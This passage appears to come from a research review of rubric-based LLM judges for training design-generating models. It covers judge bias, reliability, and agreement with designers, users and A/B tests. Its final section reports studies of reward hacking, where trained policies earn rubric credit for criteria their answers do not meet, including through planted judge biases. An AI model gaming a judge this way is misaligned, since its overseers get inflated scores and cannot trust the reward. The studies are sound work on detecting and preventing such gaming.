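The usual remedy for order effects is to judge each pair in both orders. Li and colleagues tried a strict version that accepts a winner only if it wins both times and otherwise records a tie. Agreement did not improve, and with Likert scales it fell from 70.3% to 68.3% for GPT-4.1 and from 67.1% to 64.4% for DeepSeek-V3, because many of the new ties were pairs with a clear winner. The procedure still has a benefit for training that agreement does not measure. When the verdicts conflict, both pages get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the pair, whereas a single comparison would have rewarded one page for its position.

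Repeated calls to the judge help when its verdicts vary at random, but not when it makes the same mistake every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

Using several judges has a similar limit, because models share many of their errors. If two judges were each right on 70% of pairs and made their errors independently, they would agree on at most 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). In *WebDevJudge*, most models agreed with one another on more than 75% of pairs. Kelly and colleagues also found that different models tended to fail on the same questions.

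Judges that use different evidence should make fewer of the same errors. Li and colleagues combined code-reading judges with the GUI agent, accepting a feature if either accepted it. This raised GPT-4.1's agreement from 65.0% to 66.2% and DeepSeek-V3's from 66.3% to 67.6%. The rule recovers working features that one judge missed, but it keeps every false positive from either. Requiring both to accept a feature would remove false positives that only one made, but would reject working features that either missed. That might suit training better, since a policy can learn to exploit false positives.

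Another remedy is to leave out criteria on which the judge is unstable. *RAR²*, by Yin, Huang and colleagues at Tencent, identifies these by judging every response several times on each criterion. Suppose a judge checks the four clinic pages five times each. On "the booking button is visible", the pages pass 5, 5, 0 and 0 times, so the criterion separates them consistently. On "the page reassures nervous parents", they pass 3, 2, 3 and 2 times. If the judge had checked each page only once, some pages could have passed the second criterion and others failed it purely by chance.

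Let φ be the share of the variance in single verdicts that comes from stable differences between responses. The rest is the judge's inconsistency, which shrinks when the method averages K verdicts. The reliability of the average is then:

reliability = Kφ ÷ (1 + (K − 1)φ)

Five verdicts raise reliability from 0.3 to 0.68 if φ is 0.3, but only from 0.1 to 0.36 if φ is 0.1. *RAR²* estimates the probability that a criterion's reliability is at least one half, and drops the criterion from the reward for that group of responses if the probability is too low. With five verdicts, reliability reaches one half when φ is one sixth. *RAR²* keeps a criterion if there is too little evidence to decide or if a developer has marked it as protected.

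The tests used medical, legal and financial questions, with 16 responses to each. Criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench. Dropping unreliable criteria raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 30.6 to 33.7 and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 43.9 to 47.5. The baseline averaged the same number of verdicts per criterion, so the gain came from dropping the unreliable criteria. Performance levelled off at five verdicts per criterion. Using seven took 40% more calls and changed the scores by at most 0.54%.

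*RAR²* also shows that a consistent judge can be less accurate. The judge gave steadier verdicts when it always chose its most probable output, but its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than with sampling and high reasoning effort. A judge that always miscounts the buttons on a page would likewise pass the reliability test. In design, the method might also remove the criteria that matter most, since judgements of tone and taste are likely to be among the least stable. A developer could protect those criteria, but their noise would then stay in the reward.

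*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* leaves as few decisions as possible to the judge. If a criterion has a checkable answer, a model extracts the relevant value from the response, and a fixed program compares it with the target. The model never sees the target, so it can't copy it. The judge handles the remaining criteria from text alone, because if it saw the image, it could work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave it.

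The researchers tested these safeguards on questions about images, using responses designed to deserve no credit. The table shows how often the model gave credit anyway.

| Setting | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Target and image visible | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No fixed program | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

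Accuracy on ordinary responses stayed near 95% in every setting, so a test on ordinary responses alone would not have shown the difference. A judge of web pages needs the image, but a program can measure contrast, count buttons and detect overlaps, which avoids some of the perception errors that Kelly and colleagues describe.

Training the judge had larger effects. In the same study, it raised accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%, measured against the combined verdicts of stronger models. Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge to rank correct answers above altered ones, which cut its errors from 23.5% to 14.3%. On UXBench, Mao and colleagues raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 52.5% to 79.6%, well above Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their first attempt failed because defect-free screens dominated the training data, and the model learned to answer that nothing was wrong. They fixed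 this by adding varied examples of defects and keeping only the defect-free screens on which the untrained model gave inconsistent answers.

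## Do rubric scores agree with expert designers?

How often a judge can match expert designers depends on how often the designers agree with one another. In Peng and colleagues' study, designers agreed on app screens 62.4% of the time. Agreement was lower in Zhu and colleagues' study, where panels of five designers made 21,600 individual choices about posters, logos and social media graphics on nine criteria.

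The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two people's rankings of the same items. It is the share of pairs that both people order the same way, minus the share they order differently. Identical rankings give 1, and random ones average 0. A tau of 0.2 means two designers order 60% of pairs the same way and 40% differently.

| Criterion | Kendall's tau | Pairs on which two designers agree |
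|---|---|---|
| Requested text appears correctly | 0.224 | 61% |
| Elements are where the prompt puts them | 0.182 | 59% |
| Overall preference (two panels) | 0.163 and 0.159 | 58% |
| Mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% |
| Requested colours appear | 0.144 | 57% |
| Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 56% |
| Typographic craft | 0.119 | 56% |
| Colour harmony | 0.103 | 55% |

The designers in Zhu and colleagues' study agreed about twice as much on whether the requested text appeared and was spelled correctly as they did on colour harmony. Zhu and colleagues report this as agreement on typography, but the designers agreed hardly more on typographic craft (the choice of fonts, spacing and sizes) than on colour harmony. They generally agreed more when the prompt gave them something to check, but even the highest figure is modest. The same calculation gives 57% for people ranking sushi, 61% for people rating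 films and 65% for people comparing photo-style images from AI models.

Designers also use rating scales differently. Zhu and colleagues asked designers to flag images with elements that the prompt didn't call for. One designer found a major problem in 3% of images and another in 26%. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14 in one panel and 0.17 in the other. In Peng and colleagues' study, the share of preferences that a designer called slight ranged from 6% to 99.5%. A judge that reproduced one designer's scores exactly could therefore look far too harsh or too lenient to another.

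*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) invited 194 professionals to compare websites and web apps that ten AI tools had built from the same 30 briefs. Instead of using a rating scale, it asked a single question: "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" Of the professionals, 65.5% were designers, and many also worked as developers or researchers. They had to view each page in full, didn't know which tool had made it, and couldn't declare a tie.

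In the ranking from 4,075 votes, Orchids came first, winning 67.5% of its comparisons, and Replit came last with 38.9%. The 95% intervals for the top two tools overlap, and Figma Make worked from shortened briefs because of its input limit. *UI-Bench* is more useful as an expert standard for whole tools than for single pages, because ten tools and 30 briefs give 1,350 possible pairs of pages, or about three votes per pair. Jung and colleagues did not test an AI judge against these votes.

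### How often judges match people

Zhu and colleagues tested nine judges: six open vision models and three models built to score images. For each pair of images, the judge had to pick the one that most of the five designers preferred. The best judge succeeded on 54.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the difficulty came from the order of the images. When the researchers swapped them, the vision models chose the same position again on 44% to 87% of pairs, which counted as half right. When a model chose the same image both times, it agreed with the majority 55% to 66% of the time. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%.

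None of those judges was a leading commercial model. In Peng and colleagues' tests on app screens, GPT-5 matched an individual designer's choice 57.7% of the time without seeing any examples. A model tuned on that designer's earlier choices reached 60.2%. Both are fairly close to the 62.4% of the time that two designers agreed with each other, though the models' figures come from only a fifth of the pairs.

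*ArtifactsBench* (2025), from a team at Tencent, reports a much higher figure. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used a ten-item checklist written for each task and ordered pairs of answers as experienced front-end engineers did 90.95% of the time. The researchers tested this on six models' answers to 280 tasks, chosen at random from the benchmark's 1,825. Several engineers scored the answers without seeing the judge's scores, and the researchers used the median of the engineers' scores as the human verdict.

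Six answers make 15 pairs per task, or 4,200 in total. The calculation uses all of them, and the researchers describe no step that removes close cases. They don't report how they counted ties, which six models they used, or how often the engineers agreed with one another. The models may have differed widely, since those on the benchmark's main leaderboard scored between 26 and 57 out of 100. If so, many pairs would have been easy to rank. The raters were engineers rather than designers, and half of the checklist concerns code.

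The 90.95% also applies only to Gemini judging from both code and screenshots. With the same evidence, o4-mini reached 79.4% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 71.3%. Gemini's rate was 79.1% without the screenshots and 74.9% without the code.

Xiao and colleagues validated OpenDesign, the web page benchmark they built for AesCoder, on 200 pairs of pages from ten models. Three professors and seven graduate students marked each pair as a win, tie or loss. Two annotators agreed with each other 68.7% of the time, while GPT-5 agreed with the annotators 80.9% of the time.

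A judge can agree with people more than they agree with one another without having better taste. Suppose that on every pair, eight of ten people choose the same page. Two people picked at random then agree on 64% of pairs, but a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with the average person on 80%. The people in OpenDesign agree on 68.7% of pairs, so any judge could agree with individuals on at most about 84% on average. To reach 80.9% against individuals, GPT-5 would have had to give the most common answer almost every time. It may have done so, or the figure may compare GPT-5 with a pooled answer, which is easier to match.

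*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker agreement on a different task. The system sends AI agents to act as customers on real banking and fashion websites, then recommends improvements to each site. Three doctoral students with two to four years of engineering experience decided whether each of 43 recommendations would noticeably help the user. GPT-5.4 answered the same question, and its kappa with the students' majority verdict was 0.48. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. The average kappa between two students was 0.72.

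The students' kappa of 0.72 is too strict a standard for the judge, because they reached it after debating their disagreements and changing nine labels. When they first labeled independently, their kappa was only 0.38. The judge's kappa also depends on a late change to its instructions. At first, it accepted 43% of the recommendations that people rejected, and its kappa was 0.40. Telling it to be very harsh raised its kappa to 0.48 on the same 43 recommendations. If chance agreement is about 50%, the further rise to 0.59 with GPT-5.5 means the judge agreed with people on only two or three more recommendations.

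### Why the figures differ so much

*Design Creativity Bench* (2026) and *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026) report even higher agreement, but on narrower questions. In the first, reviewers saw two pairs of designs and chose the pair whose designs were more alike. In the second, two designers decided, among other things, whether two images showed the same subject. The table compares these results with the others.

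| Study | Question | People with one another | Best judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Which graphic is better on one criterion? | 58% | 54% |
| Peng and colleagues | Which app screen is better? | 62% | 58% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Which web page is better, or is it a tie? | 69% | 81% |
| *Design Creativity Bench* | Which designs are more alike? | 85% | 89% |
| *ArtifactsBench* | Which answer scores higher? | not reported | 91% |
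| *Design Anything, Design at Scale* | Do two images show the same subject? | 96% | 94% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Would this change help the user? | kappa 0.72 | kappa 0.59 |

The last row looks low partly because its figure is kappa rather than raw agreement. If both answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.59 corresponds to about 80% raw agreement.

Agreement depends heavily on how close the two designs in a pair are in quality. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the panel split three to two on nearly half of the pairs. Dropping those pairs would raise the agreement between two designers from 58% to 73% without changing any verdict. Agreement also rises when a study compares a very strong model with a very weak one, since even a poor judge can tell a broken page from a finished one. Peng and colleagues found that designers agreed more on the types of screen where they more often called one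 version much better.

Leaving out ties also raised GPT-4.1's agreement on WebDevJudge from 70% to over 83%. *Design Creativity Bench* leaves them out too. Its best judge's 88.5% agreement covers 78 cases in which both the reviewers' combined vote and the judge picked a winner. Forcing a choice has the opposite effect, because designers who find two screens equally good still have to pick one, which lowers agreement among them.

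*Design Anything, Design at Scale* compares its judges with people only on items where both designers agreed. This removed few items, because the designers agreed on 96% of one set and 93% of the other. Requiring unanimous agreement in Zhu and colleagues' panels would discard 83% of the pairs, including all those that are hard to judge.

Pooling labels can also inflate agreement figures, though less obviously. A median or majority vote removes much of the raters' individual noise, so it is easier to predict than any one rater. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on three sets of software engineering work in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. On code readability, human raters scored 0.40 when each was compared with the median of the other eight, while an AI judge had an alpha of only 0.28 with the median of all nine. The judge seemed better than the raters only when its score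 was compared with the raters' alpha with one another, which was 0.23.

Looking only at disputed items can also make a judge seem better than human raters. On code summaries that split the raters, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the median rating far better than the raters agreed with one another. When the researchers put a human rater in the judge's place and let the other two raters decide which summaries counted as disputed, the human had a similar lead.

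A judge can also agree with designers on most items and still favour some systems over others. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale*, a second judge checked whether a set of images was consistent. It matched the designers on 92.3% of the items where they agreed with each other, but it scored one system 9.2 points lower than they did on a 100-point scale, and two others about 2 points higher. If such an error depended on visual style, a policy trained on the judge's scores would move toward the favoured style.

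### Comparing judges on one scale

He and colleagues propose a measure called Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA) that allows for disagreement among the raters. A score of 0 means that the judge is no closer to people than a scorer that ignores the work, and 1 means that it is as close to them as they are to one another. For each item, the calculation needs three average distances:

- H, the distance between two people's scores
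- J, the distance between the judge's score and a person's
- R, the distance between a random score and a person's, where random scores follow the overall frequency of people's scores

Each item gets the weight w = R − H, or zero if that is negative. Items on which people agree closely therefore count most. The overall score is:

HCA = sum of w × (R − J) ÷ sum of w × (R − H)

He and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which three people score three items from 1 to 5, and all five scores are equally common overall. The items could be three versions of the dental clinic's page.

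| Page | Designers' scores | H | R | Weight | Judge's score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | not used |

The designers disagree about page 3 more than random scores would, so it is left out of the calculation. The numerator is 2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1 = 2.67, and the denominator is 2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67 = 4.44. The judge's HCA is therefore 0.60, or 60% of the way from random scoring to human agreement.

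The formula also works for choices between two designs, if two different choices count as a distance of 1. The small model that Zhu and colleagues trained picked the majority's image on 61.1% of pairs overall, 65.3% of unanimous pairs and 60.0% of pairs that split the panel four to one. J is therefore 0.347 for unanimous pairs and 0.44 for four-to-one pairs. R is 0.5 for every pair. H is 0 when the panel is unanimous, 0.4 when it splits four to one and 0.6 when it splits three to two, so the weights are 0.5, 0.1 and 0. With 17.3% of pairs unanimous and 36.1% split four to one, HCA is about 0.33.

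The model picked the wrong image on a third of the pairs where all five designers agreed. HCA is low because it gives these pairs most of the weight, and a reward should get such clear cases right. A plain average over all pairs makes the model look almost as good as another designer. The same figures imply that it matches an individual designer on about 56% of pairs, while two designers match each other on 58%.

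HCA needs every rater's individual scores, which a published median doesn't preserve, and it becomes unstable when people agree barely more than random scores would. On code readability, one system scored 1.13, and He and colleagues warn that a score above 1 doesn't show better judgement. Their tests covered code summaries, descriptions of code changes and code readability, but not designs. On code summaries and change descriptions, scores from newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were not consistently closer to people's scores than those from the older judges.

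### Ranking models and judging pages

Some validation studies compare rankings of whole models, which is an easier test than comparing verdicts on individual requests. Suppose models A and B each build pages for ten requests. Designers prefer A's page on requests 1 to 7, and the judge prefers A's page on requests 4 to 10. Both rank A first, with seven wins out of ten, but they agree only on requests 4 to 7. That is four agreements, fewer than the five expected if the judge guessed at random.

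A judge can rank models reliably even when its single verdicts are poor, because random errors cancel out over many requests. Suppose designers prefer model A's page on 70% of requests, and a judge is right 70% of the time, with errors that don't depend on which model made the page. The judge will then pick A on 58% of requests (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Over OpenDesign's 840 requests, a lead that large is very unlikely to arise by chance.

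This explains how OpenDesign's ranking of ten models could correlate at 0.98 with a public voting site's ranking, even though its judge and human raters disagreed on about a fifth of individual pairs. In *ArtifactsBench*, Qwen2.5-VL-72B agreed with the engineers on 71% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them on 91%, but the two judges ranked the models in largely the same order. Human votes show the same pattern. *AutoDesign* (2026) uses blind human votes to rank systems that make posters from scientific papers. Alpha for the individual votes was only 0.101, which is close to chance.

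This kind of averaging isn't possible within a GRPO group. The most relevant test would therefore compare a judge with individual designers on pairs of pages that one model made for the same request, including close pairs. Of the studies here, Peng and colleagues' comes closest, because designers compared four versions of each screen from two strong models. GPT-5's 57.7% in that study is a better guide to how well a judge can rank a policy's attempts than the 91% from *ArtifactsBench*.

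## Do rubric scores agree with end users?

Studies use "user preference" to mean three things: votes by visitors to a website that compares AI models, ratings by people recruited for a survey, and records of what people did on a live page, such as booking or buying. These measures can differ from one another and from experts' judgments.

Votes, surveys, bookings and expert reviews measure different things. Someone who requests a dental clinic page on a comparison site might look at two results for a minute and vote for the one with the hippo. This voter has no child with toothache and may never try to book. A survey participant answers a specific question, such as whether the page looks trustworthy, usually from a picture. A parent's decision to book also depends on price, distance and how much pain the child is in, so the design may change bookings only slightly. A false notice that only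 two appointments remain might also increase bookings, although parents would resent it and designers would reject it. Experts also look for faults that most users don't notice or that affect only some users, such as poor contrast.

### Votes on comparison sites

Design Arena, like WebDev Arena, the source of the pairs in *WebDevJudge*, lets people create web pages with various models and ranks the models by votes on the results. Xiao and colleagues put its community at hundreds of thousands of voters. Neither site samples the people a page is meant for, and the relabelling of WebDev Arena pairs showed that single votes are noisy.

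Xiao and colleagues compared OpenDesign's automatic ranking of ten models with Design Arena's leaderboard of 22 September 2025. Kendall's tau was 0.91, so 43 of the 45 possible pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings. The rankings shared two of their top three models and four of their top five, and their rank correlation was 0.98. These figures imply that the rankings differed only by two swaps, one between third and fourth place and the other between fifth and sixth.

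Both swaps were near the top, where models are hard to tell apart. In OpenDesign's published results, the six best mainstream models scored within 3.4 points of one another, while the weakest scored about 40 points lower. The automatic ranking therefore reproduced the large differences that voters saw, but this agreement is weak evidence that it would match voters on small differences. The agreement also doesn't show how well the judge predicts votes on single pages.

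### Ratings from recruited participants

In *MLLM as a UI Judge*, Luera, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges give the same ratings as ordinary people. They recruited 500 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them 30 static screens: landing pages, digital receipts and catalogues. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "The UI looks easy to use", from 1 to 7. The researchers removed hasty and incomplete responses, and six screens that were not professionally made, which left 9,296 responses.

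GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Llama model rated the same screens, taking the role of "an average user". The researchers took the median of ten ratings per judge. They then showed the judges two screens at a time and asked which was better on each quality. A judge was correct if it chose the screen with the higher average human rating.

| Quality | People's average | Claude's average | Claude, correct pairs | GPT-4o, correct pairs |
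|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 5.82 | 5.10 | 78% | 75% |
| Aesthetically pleasing | 5.92 | 5.87 | 69% | 64% |
| Memorable | 5.81 | 5.51 | 62% | 65% |
| Trustworthy | 6.34 | 6.42 | 62% | 59% |
| Clear visual hierarchy | 6.23 | 6.37 | 61% | 57% |
| Intuitive | 6.26 | 6.71 | 58% | 60% |
| Uncluttered | 6.14 | 6.00 | 55% | 55% |
| Comfortable | 6.27 | 6.17 | 48% | 51% |
| Easy to use | 6.21 | 6.89 | 47% | 51% |

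Across all qualities, Claude and GPT-4o were each correct on about 60% of pairs, while Llama, at 53%, was close to guessing. Claude's average score of 6.08 almost matched people's 6.10, but a judge that gave every screen a 6 would have come nearly as close. All three judges scored "interesting" too low, yet Claude and GPT-4o ranked the screens more accurately on it than on any other quality. Uniformly low scores don't affect GRPO, so "interesting" would make a better training criterion than "comfortable", where the average scores were close to people's but the ranking was almost random.

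The judges' poor results for ease of use may be partly due to the human ratings. People's average ratings for the three types of screen were 6.20, 6.21 and 6.21, so there was little difference to predict. Each screen had about 390 responses, and chance could easily shift the gap between two averages by 0.1. All the judges were barely better than chance when people's ratings were nearly equal, but on the pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4o reached about 90% and Claude about 93%. Participants also never used the interfaces, so they rated how easy a screen looked to use, which can differ from how easily someone completes a booking.

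These judges date from 2024, but newer models also struggle to predict individual ratings. *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested models on LabintheWild, a data set in which people rated the appearance of websites from 1 to 9. GPT-5.5 predicted a person's exact rating 29.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for always guessing the most common rating. Its predictions were off by 1.22 points on average.

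PerceptUI is an 8-billion-parameter model trained to predict how a particular person would answer. For each training example, GPT-5.5 received the screen, a description of the participant and their actual answer, then explained why that answer suited the participant better than each alternative. PerceptUI learned to produce the explanation and the answer. In a second stage, the researchers left the model unchanged and repeatedly revised its instructions in response to its errors.

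This raised exact matches on LabintheWild to 43.5% and cut the average error to 0.88 points. On a related data set covering trust, expected usability and how typical a site looks for its kind, PerceptUI matched 56.3% of ratings, compared with 39.8% for the best untrained model. GPT-5.5 wrote the training explanations after seeing the answers, so PerceptUI's explanations may be plausible without being the participants' real reasons.

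PerceptUI was also tested on UXCar, a private survey in which about 500 people answered questions about in-car screens. It did better on questions about what a display meant or how clear it was than on questions about perception or where something appeared on the screen.

### Predicting the winner of an A/B test

WiserUI-Bench compares models' choices with user behaviour. It contains 300 pairs of interface designs, each with a winner from an A/B test, and a model must pick the design more likely to lead users to the intended action. Bougie and colleagues report how often models picked the winner when it was shown first, when it was shown second, and in both orders.

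| Judge | Winner first | Winner second | Average | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 84.6% | 56.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5 | 33.9% | 89.8% | 61.9% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5 with a debate between agents | 53.8% | 69.6% | 61.7% | 40.6% |
| PerceptUI | 62.1% | 86.4% | 74.3% | 44.3% |

GPT-5 usually chose whichever design came second. The table implies that it picked the same design in both orders on only about 38% of pairs, but on those pairs it was right 81% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures are 40% and 66%. A training system that discarded conflicting verdicts would therefore get a fairly accurate signal from GPT-5 but lose about 62% of the pairs.

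PerceptUI did best after training on separate examples, but its figures are inconsistent. A judge that is right on 62.1% of pairs in one order and 86.4% in the other must be right in both orders on at least 48.5% of pairs, but the reported figure is 44.3%.

Two studies from Amazon tried to predict A/B test results by simulating customers. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) used 67 past comparisons of marketing designs, with clicks as the measure. For each comparison, they created 1,000 AI agents, each based on a customer from the original test. Every agent saw both versions and decided whether to click.

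The simulation predicted the direction of the result in 70% of comparisons. Always predicting a win for the new version would have been right in 57% of them. Hut and Masoero do not consider the 70% figure clear evidence of predictive skill, because the simulation tended to favour the new version and most of the recorded effects were positive.

The A/B results were also noisy. Hut and Masoero estimate that two runs of the same live test would agree on the winner only 69% of the time. If the errors in the two runs are independent, even someone who knew the true direction of every effect would match at most about 81% of the recorded results. This limit is the behavioural equivalent of a human ceiling, and it is low because most changes to a marketing design have little effect.

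The agents also reacted too strongly, so the predicted effects were much larger than the real ones. Hut and Masoero corrected for this with data on customers' clicks before each test, which cut the squared error about 77-fold on 16 comparisons. They report no corresponding gain in picking winners, which a reward for ranking pages must do.

Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, report better results on clearer cases. They started with more than 90 A/B tests and removed those with uncertain outcomes, leaving 20 that measured clicks and 20 that measured subscriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated 935 customers using descriptions, called personas, based on anonymised shopping records. When each simulated customer rated both versions side by side, the average ratings pointed in the right direction in 15 of the click tests and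 16 of the subscription tests. When they rated each version separately, this fell to 8 and 9, about what guessing would achieve.

The combined accuracy of 78% comes from only 40 tests, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 62% to 88%. Accuracy also depends on the model. With the same side-by-side ratings, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 60%. Benomar and colleagues cite an earlier system, SimAB, which used personas generated from the screenshots and agreed with 67% of 47 tests.

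None of these studies links a rubric reward to user behaviour. The simulated customers predicted clicks or gave overall ratings, and the judges on WiserUI-Bench answered one question, all without a rubric. The studies also didn't train a policy on a rubric reward and then test its pages on live visitors. They show that models can sometimes predict which design will win, but they don't show that a page with a higher rubric score will get more bookings.

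### Does it help to describe the user?

Bougie et al. and Benomar et al. both varied what information the model was given about the people it was imitating. The table shows the share of UXCar answers and the number of Amazon's 40 A/B tests that the model predicted correctly.

| Information about the user | UXCar answers | A/B tests (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 22 |
| One generic description | 54.1% | 20 |
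| Another participant's profile | 52.1% | not tested |
| Demographics only | 56.3% | 19 |
| Full profile or shopping behaviour | 62.2% | 31 |

Giving PerceptUI another participant's profile was no better than giving it none, so the gain came from having the right person's profile. Training on explanations also mattered. Without it, accuracy on UXCar fell to 31.4% even with real profiles, which is below the 39.6% from always giving the most common answer.

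For the A/B tests, demographics and shopping behaviour are the best conditions to compare because both used all 935 simulated customers. The results with no persona or a generic one came from a single model call, which could not average out the effect of design order. Demographics alone predicted the results of 13 of the 20 click tests but only 6 of the 20 subscription tests.

The behaviour also had to be relevant to the decision. Personas based on people's film ratings predicted 25 of the 40 tests. Those based on a public data set of online purchases predicted 32, one more than those based on the company's own records. For the clinic, knowing whether a parent usually books appointments online would probably help more than knowing the parent's age.

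Examples of a person's earlier choices can also help, as they did with professional designers. On UXCar, using personas inferred from participants' histories gave 58.6% accuracy, slightly better than using demographics did.

Predicting a group's answers requires fewer simulated people than these experiments used. On UXCar, the predicted spread of answers improved little beyond about 64 personas. In the Amazon tests, 100 personas did about as well as all 935. Cost could still limit the use of simulated people as a reward. Bougie and colleagues estimate that a leading model costs $1.05 to $1.20 to answer five questions about one screen as 20 different people. At that price, judging a GRPO group of eight pages would cost $8 to $10 per request. A cheaper model would bring the cost below a dollar.

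## How do models learn to game a rubric?

A policy can raise its rubric reward in two ways without doing better work. The judge may credit a criterion that the work doesn't meet, or the work may meet the criteria and still fail at something the rubric leaves out. Suppose one criterion is that the dental clinic's page gives the address and opening hours. If the page gives only the address and the judge marks the criterion as met, a better judge would avoid the mistake. If the page gives both but also promises free treatment that the clinic doesn't offer, the judge is right to mark the criterion as met. A better judge would give the same reward, because the rubric has no criterion about false promises.

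The best experiments on these two failures used written answers to medical and scientific questions, not designs. A model can also game a judge through the appearance of a rendered page, which the next section covers.

### Credit for criteria that were not met

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using a separate rubric for each question. They trained it separately with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but their verdicts weren't used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

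With the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply, but the reward calculated from the reference judges' verdicts rose much less. In medicine, this reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

To see what training was teaching, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

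exploitation rate = sum of (w × N × J) ÷ sum of (w × N)

Here w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge passes the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three reference judges reject it. Otherwise, each is 0. If a policy gains credit for criteria with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the reference judges reject only the second, the rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. The measure is conservative because it doesn't count a criterion as exploited if even one reference judge accepts it.

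| Field | Weak judge, first to last checkpoint | Strong judge, range over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the answers didn't meet most of the newly credited criteria. The share of new credits that are wrong can rise because wrong credits become more common or because real gains become rarer, and the fall in the reference reward suggests that real gains had become rarer. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine, so a more capable policy did not avoid the problem.

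Wrong passes made up only 10.3% of the judge's medical verdicts, but roughly a third of all the passes it gave, because the untrained model met less than 30% of the criteria. This makes the starting rate of 39% less surprising. Training rewards only passes, so the relevant error rate is the share of passes that are wrong.

HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern. The weak-judge model's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The strong-judge model reached 31.9 at step 350 and finished at 31.6.

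Mahmoud and colleagues also measured every judge's accuracy against medical and scientific experts, giving passes and failures equal weight. The strong training judge and the reference judges all scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, while the weak judge scored about 75. When the strong judge and the reference judges disagree, it is therefore unclear which is right, and some of the 15% to 21% counted as the strong judge's errors may be the reference judges' mistakes.

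### What judges wrongly accept

The researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria across the four main runs. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples in the table are for the clinic page.

| Judge's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The page gives the address but not the opening hours |
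| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The page has a booking form, so the judge assumes it says new patients are welcome |
| Accepting the right topic without the specific claim | 29.4% | The page mentions prices but not the cost of a first visit |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both. These proportions also barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have produced more of the same kinds of errors rather than new kinds. A rubric writer can prevent many errors of the first kind by splitting compound criteria.

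*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes the second kind of error. A patient asked how often to attend check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The answer said only that guidelines differed between regions, but the judge gave it the point.

They then tested whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. As a control, GPT-5.5 deleted only general statements, and the two judges credited 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the credit rate by only 11 to 25 percentage points more than deleting general statements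 did.

### How a shortcut spreads

A policy can learn to exploit a judge's weakness without understanding it. Some of its attempts will happen to contain a feature the judge scores more highly, and training makes those attempts more likely. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, while a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a fixed format or self-praise. Because they recorded the two scores separately, they could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

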